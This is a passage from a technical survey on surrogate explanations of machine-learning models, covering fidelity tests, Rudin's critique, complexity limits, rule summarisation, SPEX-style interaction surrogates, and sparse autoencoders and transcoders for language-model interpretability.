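Each weight in a linear surrogate implies how much the target's output will change if a variable such as income rises by a given amount. Two surrogates can match the target's outputs equally well and still imply different changes. Burger showed this for a random forest trained on census data. He fitted surrogates around each of 250 people, then refitted them after shuffling the sampled values to break the correlations between variables. The largest weight moved to a different variable in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new sample. The average squared disagreement with the target stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so comparing outputs alone would have given a tester no basis for choosing between the explanations.

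The remedy is to make the change on the target and see what happens, as Tan and colleagues did when a curve suggested that a credit network treated one variable backwards. Chlenski and colleagues turned this kind of check into a score for their comparison of open and closed language models. They measure a model's answer to a yes-or-no question x by its log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then delete one sentence i from the prompt and record the effect, Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i). If the log-odds fall from 2.0 to 0.5, the sentence contributed 1.5 towards "yes". For a stand-in S and a target T, the two scores are squared correlations:

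- agreement on answers: r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T), across all prompts
- agreement on effects: r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T), across all deletions

The main comparison used 3,270 prompts and 27,516 deletions on four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The medians from the first section, 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for effects, cover all pairs of these eleven models. When an open model was the proxy for a closed one, the case that matters in practice, the medians were slightly lower, at 0.67 and 0.40.

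The gap between the two scores depends heavily on which questions are in the comparison:

| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Any two competent models lean towards "yes" when the correct answer is yes and "no" when it is no, which is enough to produce a high correlation across all the questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, the correlation mostly reflects whether the models are confident about the same questions, and they agree on that much less. Deletions don't have this problem, because Δℓ compares a model with itself on the same question and the general lean towards one answer cancels out.

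So the 0.72 agreement on answers overstates how alike the models are. Agreement on effects stays between 0.43 and 0.56 however the questions are divided, well above the 0.18 expected by chance (estimated by shuffling the effects) and well below the 0.91 or more from repeated runs. Agreement on effects also depends on the size of the change. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, it dropped to 0.17, while agreement on answers stayed at 0.72.

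A stand-in that averages 0.45 can still be quite good on many prompts. For GPT-4o, the best open stand-in was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded 29% of the time, and counting shared words 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict which prompts it would do well on.

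These tests require log-odds from the target, and some companies don't provide them. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models for this reason.

### Claims checked against planted faults

Explanations usually can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows what the target does. One solution is to plant a fault in the target and see whether the explanation reveals it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 faulty copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

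OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query them but not inspect them, and its instructions did not mention planted faults. Each audit produced a surrogate and a list of suspected problems. The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate an analyst might fit. In the 72 audits of models with a planted fault, GPT-6 Astra found the fault 69 times. A script the researchers wrote with the three kinds of fault in mind found all 24 faults.

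The other suspected problems were much less reliable. A program checked 1,089 of them against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed were real but too small to count, typically small steps in tree-based models, but 15% of all the checked problems were not in the model at all. Anyone who trusted the list because of the surrogates' high fidelity would have investigated many false alarms.

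The high fidelity also made the surrogates harder to read. The median surrogate had 128 terms, about three times the analyst's 42, and a doctor could hardly take in that many.

### Internal causes

The last test in the table doesn't apply to most surrogates, because they have no inner steps to compare with a network's. Two language models do have comparable parts, and Chlenski and colleagues compared them. When they deleted a sentence, the final internal vectors of two open models moved by similar distances, with a median agreement of 0.84. But agreement on how far the movement pointed towards "yes" or "no" was only 0.20. The attention patterns, which the first section described as nearly identical, accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of deletion.

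Looking inside a model is not automatically a stricter test than querying it, because two models can have similar attention patterns for reasons that have little to do with their answers. To compare causes, a tester has to change an internal value in the model and check that the same change in the proxy has the same effect. Replacement models built with transcoders allow such tests, though they won't necessarily do well on them.

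Access to a network's weights is of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret them. Liu and Yang audited two networks with and without access to the weights, and the surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951 with access and 0.947 without it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that nobody should rely on surrogates for high-stakes decisions, because surrogates are imperfect. If an explanation model agrees with the target 90% of the time, she argues, it is wrong 10% of the time. People who don't know which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the target either.

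This version of the argument is not very strong, because anyone who has the target's answer for a case can check whether the surrogate gives the same answer, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. The dangerous errors are those where the answers match but the reasons differ, as may have happened with ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The tests above support her. Burger's surrogates had nearly identical fidelity but often disagreed about the most important variable.

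Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read from the start. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful variables. She says a list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also do harm, because if 1% of the entries contain a typing error, more than half of the completed forms will have at least one. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed fixable faults in the data.

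The stroke models fit this pattern. Liu and Yang scored each one by how often it ranked a patient with a bad outcome above a patient without one. Logistic regression, the simplest type they tried, scored 0.794 for both outcomes, and the neural networks scored 0.791 and 0.789. A hospital would have had no reason to pick the neural networks and then explain them with a surrogate.

But Rudin's advice is useful only to people who choose the model. A defendant or a journalist cannot replace COMPAS with three rules, and may have nothing better than a surrogate. For some tasks, nobody has a readable model of similar accuracy. No set of rules short enough to read can do what a large language model does, for example. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that developers can make parts of such systems readable without losing accuracy.

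### Surrogates as idealised models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that an inaccurate model need not fail as an explanation. He is responding to what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that surrogates probably provide no significant understanding because they compute something different from the target and sometimes give different answers. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but points out that many good scientific models have them too.

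The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law predicts pressure fairly well in a wide range of conditions and helps students understand gases. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the pattern that bats who return favours do better in the long run.

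Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in similar ways. It replaces the target with a sum that a person could work out on paper, and it sets the weights of minor variables to zero, which signals that they make no important difference. It also ignores large changes to the input, which is reasonable if an applicant can make only small changes.

The analogy refutes the claim that surrogates can never explain, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate does. Scientists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down because they can measure real gases. A surrogate's limits are rarely known unless someone has tested it on unusual inputs. The zero weights can also mislead. In the first section's bank example, the surrogate based on savings accounts gives income a weight of zero, although income is the only variable the bank uses. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree with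 one another and that successful uses may be relatively rare for now.

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends very simple global surrogates, such as short rule lists and small trees, but doubts that they are idealisations in the usual sense. Scientists expect to remove some idealisations as computers and mathematics improve, but restoring all the detail missing from a surrogate would just reproduce the target, which would be no easier to understand. Other idealisations keep only the true causes of an event. We cannot say that surrogates do this, since many different ones match the target equally well and may use different variables. This is a serious problem for Fleisher's point about zero weights, because two equally good surrogates can have different weights equal to zero.

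Páez instead treats a surrogate as a tool and judges it by what people can do with it, such as using the target sensibly or changing its decision. The method works only when the input variables mean something to the user. He also wants more tests with real users, and cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers on one type of explanation included any.

This defence is more convincing because it sets a standard that a surrogate can fail. In practice, Páez's standard is a test by intervention, in which the changes that a surrogate recommends must work on the target. The savings-account surrogate fails this test because its advice would not get anyone a loan.

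His examples, however, partly support Rudin. One, a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial, uses only age and past failures to appear in court. On a data set of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests with 64 variables. But its builders had fitted it to real outcomes, not to a black box's answers, and a court that had it would not need the random forest.

### The UK regulator's advice

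The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published guidance for organisations that have to explain decisions made with AI. *Annexe 3* of that guidance (April 2024 version) recommends surrogates mainly for diagnosing and improving models, and says they can help expose bias and overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). It warns that surrogates often miss non-linear relationships and interactions among many variables, and calls the trade-off between readability and fidelity "seemingly unavoidable".

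The guidance expresses more doubt about local methods, noting that LIME is sensitive to neighbourhood size and that SHAP has trouble with related variables.

The warnings are sound, but the ICO suggests only R² for checking a surrogate against its target. An organisation that did no more than this would compare only the two models' outputs, and Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate, with an R² of 0.92, would look excellent.

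## Why fitted proxies fail on very complex models

Surrogates work best on targets with a few dozen input variables that mean something to the reader, such as income or age. On an image classifier or a language model, a fitted proxy can fail for four separate reasons:

- The surrogate may have to be enormous to reach a given fidelity.
- Even if a large surrogate reaches it, nobody may be able to read the result.
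- Single pixels and tokens make poor input variables, because they mean little on their own.
- Fitting the surrogate may take more queries than anyone can run.

More computing power pays for more queries, but it doesn't make a list of 10,000 rules any easier to read.

### How large a surrogate has to be

A surrogate tree can need more than a million leaves to match a target with only 20 yes-or-no inputs. One such target is the parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. If a path in the tree tests only 19 of the inputs, two combinations reach its leaf, one with a yes for the missing input and one with a no. The target gives them opposite answers, so whatever the leaf outputs, it is right for only one of them. If the path leaves out more inputs, the leaf is still right for only half of the combinations that reach it. To match the target on every combination,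 each path must therefore test all 20 inputs, so the tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations.

Accepting a lower fidelity saves little. If a share r of the combinations reach leaves whose paths test everything, the tree's fidelity is

r + (1 − r)/2

A fidelity of 90% requires r = 0.8, which still takes 838,861 leaves. An ordinary greedy algorithm would stop before the first split, because no split reduces the impurity until a path has already tested 19 inputs. The best linear surrogate doesn't help either, since all its weights are zero. Yet a person can describe the target in one sentence: count the yeses and check whether the total is odd.

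How large a proxy must be depends heavily on its type. One type is a set of rules that each output "yes" under certain conditions, with "no" for every case that no rule covers. To match a majority vote over 21 inputs, every rule must require at least 11 yeses, because a rule that required fewer would also cover a case in which all the other inputs are no, and would get that case wrong. The rule that covers a case with exactly 11 yeses must therefore require those 11 and no others, so it can't cover any other case with exactly 11. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs out of 21, and each needs its own rule.

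A linear model can also compute the majority vote of 21 inputs, using equal weights and a threshold of 11. A single node in one of Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees can do it too, because it can test whether at least 11 of 21 conditions hold. Majority is also easier to approximate than parity. A stump that copies one of the 21 inputs agrees with the vote 58.8% of the time, while a tree that tests 19 of parity's 20 inputs does no better than chance. Whether a model is too complex for a proxy therefore depends on the kind of proxy.

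### Questions that are hard to answer about a network

Someone who wants an explanation often has a specific question, such as which change would reverse a decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is for a computer to answer four such questions about models with yes-or-no inputs.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
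|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the remaining combinations get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

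"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known algorithm is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. They expect the Σ₂ᵖ and #P problems to be harder still.

For a linear model, finding out whether flipping k inputs would change a decision is mostly a matter of sorting. If the model approved an applicant, you can rank the inputs by how much each one adds to the score, flip the top k and check whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, no other set of k flips would change it. This method fails for a neural network because the effect of one flip depends on the other inputs.

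The third row is a problem for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. The path to a leaf always gives a set of inputs that determines the answer, but that set is rarely guaranteed to be the smallest. Suppose a lender's tree splits on income first, then refuses everyone with high debt, whatever their income. The path for an applicant with high debt includes both income and debt, although debt alone determines the refusal. In a large tree, finding the smallest such set is NP-complete.

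Counting is easier for linear models than its entry suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model as closely as the user wants, whereas under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can do so for neural networks. They also show that the first question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given limits on the precision of the weights and an assumption common in a finer branch of complexity theory. Later papers, including *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), study explanations that need to hold only with a certain probability.

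The results also imply that no fast surrogate method can turn every network into an equivalent tree, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. The first question can be answered quickly for trees, so such a method would also answer it quickly for networks. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network that isn't much larger. A small network can therefore compute the parity of 20 inputs, for example, while the equivalent tree has more than a million leaves.

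These results concern the hardest models of each kind. The proofs rely on networks built to encode logic puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar, so the results don't show that a particular credit network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limits of their work, along with the restriction to single predictions. "Fast" also doesn't mean readable. Time is measured relative to the model's size, so a tree with a million leaves still counts as easy.

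### Rule sets too large to read

Evidence from trained models is less extreme than the parity case, but still discouraging. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (*Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, 2023) note that a supposedly interpretable tree may have hundreds of nodes and tens of levels. They trained a random forest of 50 trees on home-equity loan applications and fitted a surrogate to it. The surrogate had 384 rules with 3,019 conditions in total, and 343 of the rules had more than five. The bank staff who tested SuRE almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time.

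Their remedy is a summary of the rules whose coarseness the user can adjust. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the two most similar rules that give the same answer.
2. Merge them into the narrowest rule that covers both. If one refuses applicants with debt between 10% and 20% and the other refuses those with debt between 15% and 35%, the merged rule refuses everyone between 10% and 35%. A condition that appears in only one of the two rules disappears.
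3. Count the original rules that fall entirely inside the merged rule. Keep the merger only if the share of them that give the same answer is at least a threshold, ρ.
4. Repeat until no merger passes.

With ρ = 1, a merged rule can't contain any original rule that contradicts it. Lower thresholds allow exceptions, which the user can inspect. On the loan data, the algorithm gave these results:

| Threshold ρ | Rules | Conditions | Agreement with the 384 rules |
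|---|---|---|---|
| before merging | 384 | 3,019 | 100% |
| 1.00 | 351 | 2,603 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 293 | 2,008 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 234 | 1,497 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 158 | 941 | 73% |

The coarsest version contradicts the surrogate on more than a quarter of the applicants and still has 158 rules, with an average of six conditions each. The last column compares the summary only with the surrogate, so it doesn't directly measure how well the summary matches the random forest. Adilova and colleagues suspect that merging worked badly here because many rules with opposite answers were close together. Some differed in just one condition, so widening a rule slightly soon made it cover applicants who belonged to its neighbour.

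Merging worked better on a tree that classified recordings of fetal heart rates as healthy, suspect or pathological. It cut the number of rules from 109 to 64 with 96% agreement. One merged rule had a single condition and correctly described 881 of the 1,700 recordings.

Merging rules worked best when the target predicted a number and the user could accept a range. A model of the energy needed to form certain materials had 396 rules, and the true values lay between 0 and 0.77. When Adilova and colleagues let each merged rule predict a range up to 0.35 wide, 11 rules were enough, without any contradictions. They then summarised the 133 original rules behind one of those 11 using a narrower range, which gave nine rules. A reader can go from a rough overview to the part that matters this way, though each step covers less of the model.

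*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach for models that combine many trees. Those in the study had between 2,126 and 81,000 rules. At half a minute per rule, reading all the rules in the largest model would take 675 hours. RuleExplorer shows 80 rules at a time in a grid like RuleMatrix's. It chooses them by solving an optimisation problem that rewards matching the full model's predictions and including unusual rules. A rule counts as unusual if a simple model trained on all the rules predicts a different answer when given that rule's conditions.

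The user can select some of the rules and zoom in. The tool then gathers the hidden rules most similar to the selected ones and picks a new set to represent that neighbourhood. Users can eventually reach any rule, which would be impossible if the tool discarded all but the best 80.

On held-out data from six data sets, the first 80 rules matched the full models between 83.5% and 97.4% of the time. RuleMatrix never scored higher with the same number of rules. Li and colleagues also worked with a bank manager and a data scientist to examine the 20 most unusual rules in a credit-card model. They traced two to wrongly labelled applicants and 16 to spurious associations, such as approvals that seemed to depend on having a driving licence. Correcting these and other faults in the data raised accuracy from 83.6% to 88.6%. However, the researchers had enlarged the test set with synthetic applicants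 that the same manager helped to label, so some of the gain may have come from the model moving closer to the manager's own judgement.

Experts liked the tool, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with other tools in a user study. Zooming also does not reduce the number of rules behind each decision. The credit-card model was a random forest of 200 trees. Each applicant follows one path through every tree, so 200 rules vote on every decision, and understanding one rule explains only one of those votes.

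### Pixels and words as input variables

Every rule in these examples refers to something a loan officer or a doctor can recognise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and none of them has a fixed meaning. A surrogate tree could test whether the red value of one pixel exceeds 0.4, but if the photographer had moved the camera slightly, that pixel might show the background instead of the dog. The surrogate's answer could easily change while the target's stayed the same, so even a small tree could be useless to its reader.

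Text causes a different problem because token positions have no fixed meaning. The seventh token may be "never" in one prompt and "of" in the next, so a rule about the seventh token isn't useful across prompts. Researchers avoid this by fitting a surrogate to one prompt at a time, as LIME does, and replacing words, sentences or image patches with a blank placeholder. The surrogate's variables are then meaningful, but it explains the model's behavior on only that prompt.

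Words also interact too strongly for a simple list of weights. Suppose a film review contains the phrase "never fails to impress", and a sentiment model gives these scores when a researcher masks one or both of the first two words:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | +3 |
| masked | kept | −3 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | masked | +1 |

The best linear surrogate accounts for only 20% of the variation in these scores. It gives "fails" a weight of zero, although masking that word in the full sentence lowers the score from 3 to −1. To capture this effect, the surrogate needs a term for the pair of words.

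### Why masking takes so many queries

A prompt of n words has 2^n masked versions, and computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary target model requires running the model on all of them. That takes about a million queries for 20 words. For 100 words, a computer running a billion queries per second would need about 40 trillion years. Fitting a surrogate with a term for every small group of words is hardly more practical, since 1,000 words form 8.25 trillion groups of five.

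Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get around this by assuming that only a few groups matter. Their surrogate has the form

g(m) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^c(T, m)

Here m is a masked version of the prompt, T is a group of words, F(T) is the strength of that group, and c(T, m) is the number of words in T that m keeps. Each term changes sign when one of its words is masked. In the film review, "never" has a strength of −1, "fails" has 0 and the pair has 2. With both words kept, the terms add up to the expected total, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

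Each term in SPEX is a parity function, so the parity of 20 inputs, which needs a tree with over a million leaves, takes only one term. But the majority vote over 21 inputs, which a linear model expresses with equal weights, needs 1,048,576 terms. SPEX does well only if the target suits this representation, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if no small set of strong terms exists.

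To find the strong terms without trying every group, SPEX borrows from the theory of error-correcting codes:

1. Generate 256 masking patterns from a small random table and query the target on each. With patterns chosen in this way, the possible terms fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total strength in each bin. If strong terms are rare, many bins contain only one.
2. Query the target again with certain words switched in every pattern, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. The total in a bin changes sign if its strong term contains an odd number of the switched words. Each repetition thus gives one yes-or-no clue about which words the term contains.
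3. Decode the clues. SPEX chooses the switched words according to a BCH code, a type of code that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. The decoder can identify the right words even if weaker terms in the bin have corrupted some of the clues.
4. Subtract every term found so far. A bin that held two strong terms may now hold one, so decode again until nothing new appears.

SPEX does this with three random tables, because two strong terms that share a bin in one table will probably be in different bins in another. The number of queries is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, where the 5 sets how many errors the code can correct. That comes to 21,504 queries for prompts of 12 to 36 words and only twice as many, 43,008, for prompts of 974 to 1,992 words.

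Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small model that classifies film reviews and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions about texts. They masked words in two of the three tasks and whole sentences in the other. Their "faithfulness" score measures fidelity. It is the R² between the surrogate's and the target's outputs on 10,000 randomly masked prompts.

| Task | Length of prompt | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
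|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
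| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative score means the surrogate did worse than always guessing the average. This measure is a little unfair to SHAP, whose values are meant to add up to the output for the complete prompt, rather than to predict outputs for masked ones. SPEX had the highest score in every row, but its lead over LIME shrank as prompts became longer, falling from 0.49 to 0.10 on questions about several articles.

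The test also becomes less relevant for long prompts. A random mask removes about half the words, which leaves text that nobody would write, and the complete prompt is as far as possible from this typical test case. A score of 0.71 for a review of more than 1,000 words is therefore weak evidence of how well the surrogate describes the target's behavior on the actual review.

Stronger evidence comes from a trick question in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would not help them but might strain a muscle. Given the statement "You should not pull the lever", the Llama model correctly answered "true" only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found that many words in the sentence about muscle strain pushed the model towards the wrong answer, although that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%,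 so the surrogate had identified a real effect.

In another example, with a 128-sentence prompt, the strongest group of three sentences contained exactly the ones that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This is weaker support because the annotators marked what a person would need, and the model might have used something else.

The surrogates are still hard to read. They averaged 370 terms for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest, and many of the terms represented groups of words. Kang and colleagues concede that going through the terms by hand can be slow.

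### Fewer queries with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of queries for one explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by using a pattern in the strong terms. If a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from a strong group were also strong.

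Trees suit this pattern because each split adds one more variable to those already on the path. ProxySPEX masks words at random, queries the target and fits gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. There may be thousands of trees, and they aren't meant to be read. The algorithm converts them exactly into the kind of terms SPEX uses. It works up from the leaves, replacing each split on a word with the average of the two branches plus half their difference multiplied by a term for that word. It then keeps the strongest terms, and about 200 were enough to preserve the fidelity of the full set.

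For a review of 256 words, Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 queries, compared with 35,328 for SPEX at its usual setting. On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster for the review model and five times faster for the captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four tasks with up to 512 words per prompt, its fidelity was on average roughly 15% to 25% higher than a linear surrogate's.

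ProxySPEX loses its advantage when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same inputs. Butler and colleagues built an artificial target from ten parity terms, each covering five random inputs, with no smaller terms underneath. The boosted trees did badly, for the same reason that a greedy tree can't find a useful first split on the parity of 20 inputs. If a language model relies on such a combination of words, ProxySPEX may miss it, and a low fidelity score would be the only warning.

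Butler and colleagues also used attention heads instead of words as inputs, treating each of the 96 heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as either on or off. They switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads, out of 2^96 possible, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each, which took about two and a half hours in total. They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to remove. On the other 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those pruned with a linear surrogate or with the best of 5,000 random choices.

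This intervention on the model's internal parts shows which heads matter together but, as Butler and colleagues point out, not how the model computes its answer from them.

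## Readable replacements for parts of a language model

To follow a language model's computation step by step, a proxy needs inner parts that correspond to the language model's own and are small enough to name. Replacement models get these parts from components that are trained to imitate the language model's MLPs and then replace them.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

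Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it.

A reader who knows the directions can still recover the concepts with dot products. A dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. If only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the dot products with A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer holds (0, 0). Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

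Another drawback, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, is that neurons often have non-zero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is really active.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions like A, B and C from data. It takes a vector from one place in the model, converts it into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

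z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃ = W_dec z + b_dec

- h is the original vector, with d numbers, and h̃ is the rebuilt one.
- z is the list of n feature activations. Hanna and colleagues note that n is often 32 times d or more.
- W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each feature. This row is the feature's encoder vector, and its dot product with h determines how active the feature is.
- W_dec has one column for each feature. This column is the feature's decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation.
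- b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training.
- f removes small or negative values. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, JumpReLU does the same to everything below a learned threshold, and Top-k keeps only the k largest values.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

‖h − h̃‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the two vectors. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the two-neuron example, the vector (1, 0) equals A, but it also equals 2A + B + C. Both versions rebuild it perfectly, but the activations add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours using A alone. (Top-k limits the number of active features directly and needs no penalty.)

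Training favours accurate descriptions with few active features. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, but the features often match recognisable concepts. However, Barez and colleagues report that two training runs with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and advise treating the result as one workable decomposition instead of the true one.

### Transcoders

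A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active before an MLP and another feature is active after it. Between them are thousands of neurons, each computing a nonlinear function of its input. A researcher can measure how much the surname feature affects the later one on one input, but the effect may differ on the next.

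Transcoders avoid this problem by imitating the MLP itself. They use the same two equations, but h is now the MLP's input, and training compares the result with the MLP's output:

‖MLP(h) − h̃‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The MLP's neurons then drop out of the analysis. If feature s is in an earlier layer than feature t, Dunefsky and colleagues show that s contributes directly to t at the same token by

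zₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

where zₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. If the dot product is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 2.0. Only the activation depends on the input. The 0.4 is a fixed property of the two transcoders.

The same calculation can help label a feature before anyone looks at texts that activate it. The researchers took the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and computed its dot product with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, many of them Polish.

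The researchers also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random features from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. This difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but it suggests they are not much harder.

### Features that write to many layers

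If every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept can reappear in layer after layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which the model was shown the pair Zagreb and Croatia and had to name the counterpart of Copenhagen. One path through the model consisted of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next.

A cross-layer transcoder can replace such a chain with a single feature, which reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the equations are

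a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector that the features in layer ℓ read, a(ℓ) is the list of their activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the MLP's output y(ℓ). The table W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors with which features in layer k write to layer ℓ. All layers train together, to minimise

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

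The first sum runs over layers, and the second over every feature i in every layer. The term ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. Without it, halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vectors would lower the penalty even though just as many features were active. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant c sets how quickly. If c · ‖dᵢ‖ is 1, an activation of 3 adds 0.995λ to the penalty and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, whereas the simpler penalty would be twice as large for the stronger activation.

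On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they can leave out real steps. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version leaves this out, so it is wrong on this point if the reinforcement also happens in the language model.

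Cross-layer transcoders are also larger. One with 17 layers of features needs 153 decoder tables instead of 17. The Anthropic researchers estimated that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several laboratories describe replications in which cross-layer transcoders generally did better than separate ones, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

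The Anthropic researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for two models:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, smallest to largest version | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Active features per token, largest version | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, largest version | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, and its transcoder had a larger error despite having three times as many features.

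### Full and local replacement models

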